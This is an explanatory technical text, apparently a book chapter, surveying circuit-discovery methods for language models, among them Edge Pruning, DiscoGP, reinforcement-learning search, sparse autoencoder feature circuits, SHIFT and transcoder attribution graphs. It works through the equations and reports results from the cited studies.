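The constant λ is the penalty for keeping an edge, so an edge is worth keeping if closing its gate would raise the divergence by more than λ with the other gates held fixed. λ resembles ACDC's threshold, except that a gate that closes early in training can still reopen.

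Trained masks are older than ACDC. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced subnetwork probing, which freezes a pretrained model and looks for a subnetwork that can do a given linguistic task. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe it as learning a gate for every weight. They point out that such a mask removes a component only by closing the gates of all its weights, and that it can't cut an individual connection between two components. The ACDC study compared ACDC with a version of subnetwork probing that prunes whole components. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, that version did much worse than ACDC, so they put the gates on the connections between components, called edges.

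### Gates that end near 0 or 1

A half-open gate has no meaning in a circuit, which either contains an edge or doesn't. The number of open gates also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Bhaskar and colleagues deal with both problems by using the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma developed for pruning networks. Each gate has one learned parameter, log α, and gets a new random value at every training step:

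1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 (in practice, very slightly inside those limits).
2. Compute s = sigmoid((2/3) · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α).
3. Stretch s from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is the gate z.

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but stretching and clipping its output often makes the gate exactly 0 or 1. With log α = 0, the gate is exactly 0 on about 2.7% of draws, exactly 1 on another 2.7%, and in between on the rest. With log α = −5, it is exactly 0 on 98% of draws. The probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with log α, so gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates even though it can't directly reduce the actual number. The noise also makes it risky for the model to rely on a half-open gate, because the gate's value keeps changing.

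After training, one removes the noise and rounds each gate to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues average the gate values and choose the threshold that keeps that fraction of the gates. If the gates average 0.03, the 3% with the highest values become 1 and the rest become 0. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The rounded circuit differs slightly from the masked model optimised in training, so its faithfulness has to be measured again.

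### Edge Pruning

In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, a closed gate substitutes the counterfactual activation, as in ACDC. Component i receives

input to i = sum over earlier components j of [z(j,i) · y(j) + (1 − z(j,i)) · y′(j)]

where y(j) is component j's output in the masked model and y′(j) is its stored output on the counterfactual prompt. A gate of 0.3 passes on 30% of the first and 70% of the second.

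An ordinary residual stream doesn't allow gates on individual edges, because all later components read the same sum. With such gates, one head may have to receive the clean output of head 7.3 while another head in the same layer receives the counterfactual one. Edge Pruning therefore keeps all earlier outputs in a list and computes a separate sum for each later component. This "disentangled" residual stream takes more memory.

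Edge gates alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each component, and an edge now counts as open only if its own gate and that of its source component are both open. Closing one component gate removes all the edges that leave the component. They also replaced the fixed price λ with a target sparsity t, and added this term to the loss:

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

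where s is the current sparsity. While gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the gates, gradient ascent raises λ₁ and λ₂ for as long as the sparsity lags behind the target. The target itself rises gradually from 0. Its final value can be above 1, which is impossible to reach, because runs tend to settle a little below whatever target they are given.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, gendered pronouns, and two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. They measured the circuits on prompts they had not used to find them, which earlier studies had not done. Separate prompts matter more for masks than for scores, because tens of thousands of trainable gates can overfit a few hundred prompts.

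On the pronoun task and single-template IOI, Edge Pruning found larger circuits about as faithful as those from ACDC and EAP, and slightly more faithful small ones. On the other two tasks, its circuits were clearly more faithful. For 30-template IOI, it found a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as ACDC's circuit with 3.2%. The table compares the methods on this task when each keeps about 3.4% of the edges. Lower divergence is better, and choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69.

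| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's time hardly changes because the number of training steps stays at 3,000. With 32 prompts per step, it uses about 96,000 examples, nearly the whole larger set. EAP is about 130 times faster on the small set but does not improve with more data. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time and is usually more faithful than EAP, so the gap between masks and the best gradient scores is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

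Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. In another check, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each edge of a circuit, once from the circuit and once from the full model. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. Removing some edges had no effect on the full model but a small effect on the circuit, possibly because the circuit lacked the backups that compensated in the full model.

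### Two ways of prompting CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. Its graph has 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions with three to six literals, such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)".

An instruction prompt tells the model to evaluate the expression as True or False. A few-shot prompt shows three solved examples before the expression, with no instruction. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one mask for each kind of prompt, then tested the two circuits and their shared edges on both kinds.

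| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with few-shot prompt | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Shared edges only | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find the circuit. The circuits give the same answer as the full model on 90% and 91% of the test expressions, so they also reproduce many of its mistakes.

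The two circuits share 653 edges, or 63% of the smaller one. Two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. The shared edges alone score well above the 50% expected from guessing, and each circuit works fairly well on the other kind of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism in both settings, with some additional parts for each.

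The shared part is well supported, but the differences are harder to interpret. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds, two circuits for the same task typically shared 50–70% of their combined edges. By the same measure, the overlap between the two CodeLlama circuits is 35%. Without repeated runs on one kind of prompt in CodeLlama, we can't tell how many of the unshared edges are due to the prompt and how many are due to chance.

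A circuit of 1,000 edges is still too large to understand by inspection. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region. In an expression such as "a or b", head 8.16 attends from the operator to a, and head 10.24 attends from b to the operator and reads what head 8.16 wrote at the operator. They suggest that the two heads together compute the value of the expression. The pattern also appears when a is a long nested expression, so the model may guess the value of a and check it later. They did not test either idea with interventions.

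### DiscoGP: pruning weights and edges

DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, puts gates on individual weights as well as on edges. Its loss has three parts:

loss = faithfulness loss + λ_s · (share of gates open) + λ_c · completeness loss

The faithfulness loss is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer. The completeness loss reverses all the gates, so that only the rest of the model runs, and measures how far its output is from a uniform distribution over the possible answers. Edge Pruning has no completeness loss and checks only whether the circuit itself works.

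DiscoGP also uses different gates. It draws a noisy value between 0 and 1 for each gate but rounds it during the forward pass, so the model always runs with gates of exactly 0 or 1. The backward pass computes the gradient as if the value had not been rounded. This method, called the straight-through estimator, makes the gradient slightly wrong but avoids training with gates between 0 and 1.

Closing a gate in DiscoGP sets the gated value to zero. Yu and colleagues argue that the alternatives, averages and activations from other prompts, still carry information about the input and so make a circuit look more self-sufficient than it is. They reject the usual objection that zeros push the model into unnatural states. When they ran circuits from earlier work with everything else set to zero, accuracy fell almost to chance. DiscoGP's circuits kept nearly all of the model's accuracy, and removing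 them from the model reduced its accuracy to about chance.

This comparison favours DiscoGP, whose gates were trained with zero ablation. The older circuits were selected to work with other components set to their average or counterfactual values, and some of those values may act as constants that the model needs for every prompt. Their failure shows that they can't run alone, but they may still contain the parts specific to the task.

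In DiscoGP's circuits, the remaining attention weights were mostly in the lower layers and the remaining edges mostly in the upper ones. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has since applied the method to speech models.

Removing most edges doesn't necessarily remove many components. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that EAP and Edge Pruning kept every MLP block on every task it tested, and that DiscoGP dropped some on only one task. Its method, which puts gates on components and neurons instead of edges, kept as few as nine attention heads on the greater-than task and removed most MLP neurons.

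### Two interchangeable components

Joint training solves one of the problems that single scores can't. In the earlier toy case, the output depends on both A and B. Closing either gate removes the full logit difference of 4, so a mask trained with a moderate penalty keeps both.

The case where either one suffices is different. Suppose the loss is the missing part of the logit difference plus a price of 0.5 for each open gate:

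loss = 4 · (1 − z_A) · (1 − z_B) + 0.5 · (z_A + z_B)

| z_A | z_B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The best mask keeps either component A or component B and drops the other. The loss doesn't favour either, so small random differences in training determine which one stays. If both gates are at 0.875, the pressures on each balance exactly. If noise then moves A to 0.9 and B to 0.85, B no longer helps enough to offset the penalty for keeping it open, so its gate starts to close. As B closes, A becomes more valuable and opens further. Training ends with only A, though it would have ended with only B if the noise had gone the other way. A researcher who saw only one run might conclude that the model doesn't use the dropped component.

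DiscoGP's completeness loss can prevent this, because it penalises a circuit if B, left in the rest of the model, can still do the task. If this term has a large enough weight, keeping both components is the better solution. The outcome is less clear in real models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the same three losses plus a penalty for reusing edges, and found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that each reached 100% accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges.

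### Searching for every minimal circuit

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, try to find all the alternatives instead of one. In reinforcement learning, a policy (here a small neural network) proposes actions and learns from a reward. Their policy proposes sets of attention heads and MLP blocks, and a test accepts or rejects each set. Everything outside the set takes its activation from another prompt. The test accepts the set if

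KL(full model ‖ circuit) ≤ 0.2 · KL(full model ‖ everything replaced)

so an accepted circuit closes at least 80% of the gap. They count it as a minimal circuit only if removing any single component makes it fail.

Rewarding each proposal separately, with a bonus for small size, would lead back to the problem of A and B. A policy that always proposed {A} would get the highest possible reward. Tsui and colleagues instead reward a batch of proposals for how much it covers. Imagine a random set that includes each component with probability 0.7, and ask how likely it is to contain at least one accepted proposal. If the batch is {A}, {B} and {A, B}, the answer is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Each proposal's credit is the amount lost by deleting it:

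- Deleting {A} leaves 0.7, so {A} gets 0.21. The same goes for {B}.
- Deleting {A, B} changes nothing, because any set that contains both already contains {A}. It gets 0.

The policy therefore learns to propose {A} and {B} separately and to stop proposing the pair.

In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 476 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the method found an average of 8.9 minimal circuits per subject across ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. For the three subjects shown in detail, the median circuit had 49 to 67 components, but only 7 to 15 components appeared in every circuit for the subject.

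These circuits did much worse on new questions about the same subject than on the 12 questions used to find them, closing only 38% of the gap and no longer passing the test. ACDC, which returned one circuit per subject, closed 42%. The other methods, including a hard concrete mask, closed at most 15%, though they had to match the size of the smallest circuit the policy found. The policy's circuits answered 21% of the new questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model answered 64% correctly.

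The coverage reward also relies on the assumption that adding components to a working circuit leaves it working. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that had passed the test, 83% of the enlarged circuits in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% in Qwen3-8B failed it. Extra components can evidently interfere with a circuit.

For Qwen3-8B, with 1,188 components, the researchers arranged 24 simple tasks into a hierarchy and searched for each task's circuit only among the components found for the broader group it belonged to. They found circuits for some knowledge, arithmetic and calendar or alphabet tasks but none for grammar. They then merged the circuits for each task and ran the merged set alone. It ranked the right answer above the counterfactual one 86% of the time on its own task and 8% of the time on tasks from other groups. The second figure is so low because a circuit that doesn't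 do the task lets the counterfactual prompt determine the answer.

### Learning how to search

All the methods above except Tsui and colleagues' policy start from nothing for every new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single policy to prune GPT-2 small on many tasks, in the hope that the skill would carry over to new ones. For each task, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges. The policy then removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges at a time, or all the edges leaving one component, until it chooses to stop. After each cut it receives the change in

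w · (1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness measured with the KL divergence, and τ is a target slightly below the faithfulness of all 3,000 candidates. The weight λ is much larger than w, so the policy gains from removing edges as long as faithfulness stays above the target and loses heavily once it falls below.

Training covered four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. Khadka then froze the policy and applied it to seven new behaviours, including acronyms, simple syllogisms and subject–verb agreement. The circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, and the least faithful scored 0.83. Khadka checked them in three ways:

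- Ablating the circuit in the full model reduced faithfulness to about 0.
- Random circuits of the same size also scored about 0.
- For the six behaviours with published circuits, the policy found all the known components in four cases, 11 of 12 in another and 7 of 8 in the last.

The last check is weaker evidence than it seems, because several hundred edges can easily touch a large share of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A comparison with new policies trained from scratch on the seven behaviours gives better evidence that the policy learned something. After 80 further training iterations on a behaviour, the original policy returned circuits of 290 to 700 edges. The new policies' circuits were still 1.3 to 3.3 times as large after 200 iterations. The original policy also did more than copy the EAP-IG ranking, since 30–50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size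 chosen by scores alone.

Even so, ACDC, which searches separately for each behaviour, found the smallest circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared. Its IOI circuit had 211 edges, against the policy's 1,123. On the tenth behaviour, naming the capital of a country, ACDC never reached the required faithfulness of 0.9, and the policy reached 0.89. Applying the policy takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC's 3,400 to 20,000. But the further training adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour and the original training took about 600,000, and Khadka does not claim that the policy saves computation overall.

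### What joint optimisation costs

The loss is non-convex, so it can have several separate low points, as with A and B. Which one gradient descent finds depends on the starting values, the noise and the schedule, and it can get stuck at a poor one. If the output needs both A and B and both gates have closed, opening only one adds to the sparsity penalty without improving the output, so both stay closed. Starting with all gates open and raising the sparsity target slowly makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

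Training a mask also requires backpropagation through the model at every step. EAP needs one backward pass per batch of prompts, while Edge Pruning needs thousands of training steps. Each CodeLlama-13B circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The policies of Khadka and of Tsui and colleagues learn from forward passes alone, but they need many of them. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast method such as EAP first, as Syed and colleagues did before running ACDC. That saves compute, but the mask can't recover an edge that the first method wrongly discarded. Khadka had to leave out induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit would have required about 16,000 candidate edges.

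The number of edge gates grows quadratically with the number of components, as does the number of tests ACDC runs. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and using sparse features adds far more. Two layers with dictionaries of 16,000 features each have 256 million possible edges between them, and doubling the dictionaries raises that to about a billion. The number of gates on features grows only in proportion to the dictionary size, which has allowed researchers to train masks over sparse autoencoder features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

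## Circuits built from sparse features

Because attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are often polysemantic, researchers also search for circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a simple network with one very wide hidden layer. In the version that Marks and colleagues trained, it takes an activation vector x from one location in the model and computes

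f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to 0. The vector f contains one activation for each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Column i of the matrix W_d is the direction v(i) that belongs to feature i. If ε is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

x = f(1)·v(1) + f(2)·v(2) + … + b_d + ε

Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ · (f(1) + f(2) + …)

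The first term is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction (some versions square it). The second penalises active features, which drives most of them to exactly 0 on any given token. Each v(i) must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every feature activation and double the length of every v(i), which would halve the penalty without making the features any sparser.

The SAE learns its features without concept labels. Researchers name a feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change when they ablate it.

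The dictionary has many more features than the activations have dimensions. The residual stream of Pythia-70m has 512 dimensions, and Marks and colleagues used 32,768 features, 64 times as many. In their residual-stream SAEs, only 54 to 108 features were active on an average token.

Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. Among the units most important to a classifier of biographies, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they probably had more practice than most people. In this comparison, "neuron" meant any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. The hidden activations inside an MLP block may be a stronger baseline,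 and Arora and colleagues argue that circuits are sparse over those too.

### What the features leave out or distort

The SAEs for Pythia-70m explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the location. Even a small error can affect the model's predictions. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream after the fourth layer with its reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.58, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 44%. Such errors accumulate when SAEs are used at many locations.

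The features may also be at the wrong level of generality. In feature splitting, a large dictionary has many narrow features where a person would expect a single broad one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes with "during". No feature in their dictionary was active on all twelve, and larger dictionaries had narrower features.

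Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a broad feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a narrower feature represents them instead. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "New York" is the sum of two perpendicular directions, "US city" and "New York", each with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of λ · (1 + 1) = 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ, and it reconstructs the activation just as well. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by keeping the "US city" feature off whenever the text mentions New York. A researcher who trusts the label "US city" will then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city.

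### Finding a sparse feature circuit

Marks and colleagues search for feature circuits with gradient scores like those for heads and MLP blocks.

**Dictionaries.** They put an SAE on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and in Pythia-70m also on the token embeddings. Pythia-70m has six layers, so that makes 19 SAEs, with about 620,000 features at each token position. These SAEs have about 640 million weights in total, nine times as many as the model. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they used the published Gemma Scope SAEs, whose dictionaries are eight times as wide as the activations.

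At each location, the method writes the activation x as the sum of its features and the error ε. This leaves the model's output unchanged but makes it possible to compute a gradient for each feature. The error becomes a separate error node, which has no interpretation but shows how much of the behaviour the features fail to explain.

**Node scores.** Each feature gets an attribution score, and each error node gets one score for its whole vector. Scores computed from a single gradient were accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept nodes whose average score exceeded a threshold in absolute value. Where there was no counterfactual prompt, they estimated the effect of setting the node to zero instead.

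**Edge scores.** An edge from u to d gets the score

(u′ − u) · ∂d/∂u · ∂m/∂d

where u and u′ are the clean and counterfactual activations of the first node and m is the metric. A second threshold removes weak edges. Connections between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction, because part of the effect may pass through an MLP or attention feature that has edges of its own. Suppose that raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5 directly and by another 0.2 through an MLP feature. The gradient ∂d/∂u is then 0.7, but the edges into and out of the MLP feature already account for 0.2. Marks and colleagues subtract that part, so the direct edge counts for 0.5.

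If all prompts follow the same template, the method averages each feature's scores across prompts separately at each position, so one feature at two positions counts as two nodes. In ordinary text, the third word of one sentence has no particular relation to the third word of another, so the method first sums a feature's scores over all positions and then averages across prompts, and each feature appears only once in the circuit.

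### The subject–verb agreement test

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four sentence structures. In each, the counterfactual prompt changed only whether the subject was singular or plural.

| Structure | Example of a clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Simple | The parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like |
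| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars |

They measured faithfulness on prompts they had not used to find the circuits, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages. They scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit because early layers mostly process specific words, and the test prompts contained new ones.

In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70m's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. With neurons as nodes, accounting for half of the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing a handful of nodes from the feature circuit destroyed the model's performance, whereas the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

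These counts make the features look better than they should, because a single error node in Pythia contains 512 numbers and a neuron only one. When Marks and colleagues removed all the error nodes, performance never came close to the full model's. Most of this loss came from removing the residual stream errors. Removing only the attention and MLP errors reduced performance less.

A high threshold kept the circuit for agreement across a relative clause small enough to label by hand. In Pythia, it had 86 nodes, 17 of them error nodes. Some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural and promote verbs that match. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number to the last word of the clause. The circuit for prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of these features, so Pythia seems to handle both structures similarly.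 Gemma's circuit had 223 nodes and also contained features that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track its number.

The labelled circuits each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labels describe a mechanism that accounts for about a fifth of the performance. Nobody has checked by hand whether the hundreds of weaker nodes belong to the same mechanism.

The method doesn't require a person to choose the task. Marks and colleagues also grouped pieces of ordinary text by the activations or gradients each piece produced in Pythia-70m, and computed a circuit for each of the thousands of resulting groups. One group contained contexts in which the next word is "to" before a verb. Its circuit had two separate routes to this prediction. One was for words that "to" can directly follow, as in "excited to", and the other was for objects that can come between a verb and "to", as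 in "asked us to". The researchers had no systematic way to evaluate these circuits.

### SHIFT: removing features from a classifier

If people can interpret the nodes of a circuit, they should also be able to spot the ones that don't belong. Marks and colleagues tested this idea with a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The classifier had to distinguish professors from nurses, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Classifying by gender therefore fit the training labels as well as classifying by profession. The test data contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

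The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations, averaged over all the words in a biography.
2. Find the feature circuit behind its decisions. This circuit had 67 features in Pythia-70m and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
3. Have a person inspect each feature and set the irrelevant ones to zero. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women.
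4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using the activations of the edited model.

The table gives accuracies in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender, and 50 is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Model and measure | Original | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Trained on balanced data |
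|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, profession | 61.9 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia, gender | 87.4 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia, worst group | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma, profession | 67.7 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma, gender | 81.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma, worst group | 18.2 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons well enough to judge them, so they used the balanced labels to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias. Even with this unfair advantage, ablating the neurons raised Pythia's profession accuracy only to 75.5% and slightly lowered Gemma's.

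A much simpler baseline also did well. It classified biographies by how similar their activations were to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "faculty". Its profession accuracy was 83.3% with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma, where it beat SHIFT without retraining.

A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the test is too easy. Of the 55 features ablated in Pythia, ten came from the SAE on the token embeddings, before the model has combined any words. Ablating only those ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the full result. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The bias can also be reduced without using features. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a classifier on an early layer of Pythia gave 93.7% and 89.2%.

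The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. I would add that the result still shows people can correctly identify features related to gender. It doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a concept that the model computes from context and that deleting words couldn't remove.

### Learned masks in Gemma 9B

Using three SAEs per layer takes a lot of compute in a large model. A model with 80 layers, such as Llama-70B, would need 240 SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that uses less compute by placing SAEs at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their information from the residual stream, so anything they need from earlier layers has to pass through these points.

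The approach also leaves out error nodes, because including them lets bad SAEs score well. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, its error node would contain the entire activation, and a circuit made only of error nodes would be tiny and perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

To choose the features, the researchers trained a mask with continuous sparsification, which starts with smooth gates and gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1. The training objective was to match the full model's logit difference with few features. They compared the masks with circuits chosen by integrated gradients on four tasks:

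- In one Python task, the model has to predict either the value stored under a dictionary key or an error message if the key is missing. Masks did far better here, and integrated gradients never recovered even half of the performance.
- In a similar task with list positions, masks were also more faithful at every circuit size.
- On subject–verb agreement, the two methods were closer, but masks still needed fewer features.
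- On indirect object identification, masks were again ahead, but both methods needed many features.

In the best case, a circuit with fewer than 20 features reached 95% faithfulness. Integrated gradients may do worse here partly because it scores features one at a time. The comparison doesn't cover the full method of Marks and colleagues, which uses error nodes and many more SAEs.

A mask could find features that produce the right answer but play no part in the full model. Ablating the circuits in the full model nearly eliminated its performance, which is evidence against this, though ablating circuits found with integrated gradients sometimes reduced performance slightly more. Across ten masks trained with different sparsity penalties, the features of smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in larger ones. These runs varied the penalty, so they don't measure how much the circuit depends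 on the random seed, which made a large difference for Edge Pruning.

The dictionary circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated words. The model predicted a value if the requested name had appeared before and an error if it hadn't. To exploit this, the researchers swapped the keys and values, so that "Ethan" appeared in the dictionary only as a value, and asked for the entry under "Ethan". The correct continuation was an error message, but the model gave it a probability of only 7.8% and gave 66% to the digit "1". The unusual dictionary itself could also have confused the model, and ruling that out would require asking for a name that doesn't appear in it.

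With SAEs at only four points, the circuit contains the information the model needs but not the steps that compute it. A name that the model reads early and outputs at the end needs a feature at each of the four points, even if the model does not change it in between. This is why the circuits for indirect object identification were so large.

### Transcoders

SAE features are also awkward to connect. When an MLP block lies between two features, its nonlinearity makes the strength of their connection change from prompt to prompt. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is trained to predict the MLP block's output from the block's input, as a sum of a few features. These features replace the block's neurons, so no nonlinear block separates one layer's features from the next layer's.

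Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(k) as the residual stream at layer k, the feature activations and the predicted MLP outputs are

a(k) = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) · x(k))

ŷ(k) = sum over j ≤ k of W_dec(j→k) · a(j)

JumpReLU sets an activation to 0 if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

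λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

Here ‖W_dec‖ is the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a very active feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the SAE penalty is.

Cross-layer transcoder features write to many layers, which shortens the paths in a circuit. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. However, the original model may actually work through those repeated steps, in which case the shorter circuit is easier to read but less accurate. Cross-layer transcoders are also larger. For the 17 MLP layers of the small research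 model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, a cross-layer transcoder needs 153 decoder matrices instead of 17.

### Attribution graphs

Replacing all MLP blocks with transcoder features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement model. They don't search for circuits in it directly, because its errors build up from layer to layer. Instead, they build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time:

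1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalization.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, but keep the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as an error node.

The result is built to give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

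The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold of each feature. An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The edge from s to t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total strength of all linear routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. A feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose that one source has activation 2 and weight 0.5, another has activation 3 and weight −0.1, and an error node contributes 0.2. The input is then 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the feature is active if its threshold is below 0.9.

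Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the strength of a path is the product of its edges. The total influence of each node on every other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a feature provides 60% of the input to a second feature, which provides 50% of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from the first feature to the output would bring its total influence to 0.4. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. It typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

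A person then groups similar features to simplify the graph. The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph for this prompt, a path runs from each of the last three words of the name, through features that promote the word's first letter, to a "say DAG" feature. Ameisen and colleagues test such graphs by changing features in the original model. Reversing the sign of the "Digital" features, for example, weakened the features for the letter D, as expected from the graph.

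### How well the graphs match the model

The largest transcoder for the small research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token. When this transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% in the small model.

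Another measure is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. On one example prompt, this share was 61% with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with ordinary transcoders. For an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

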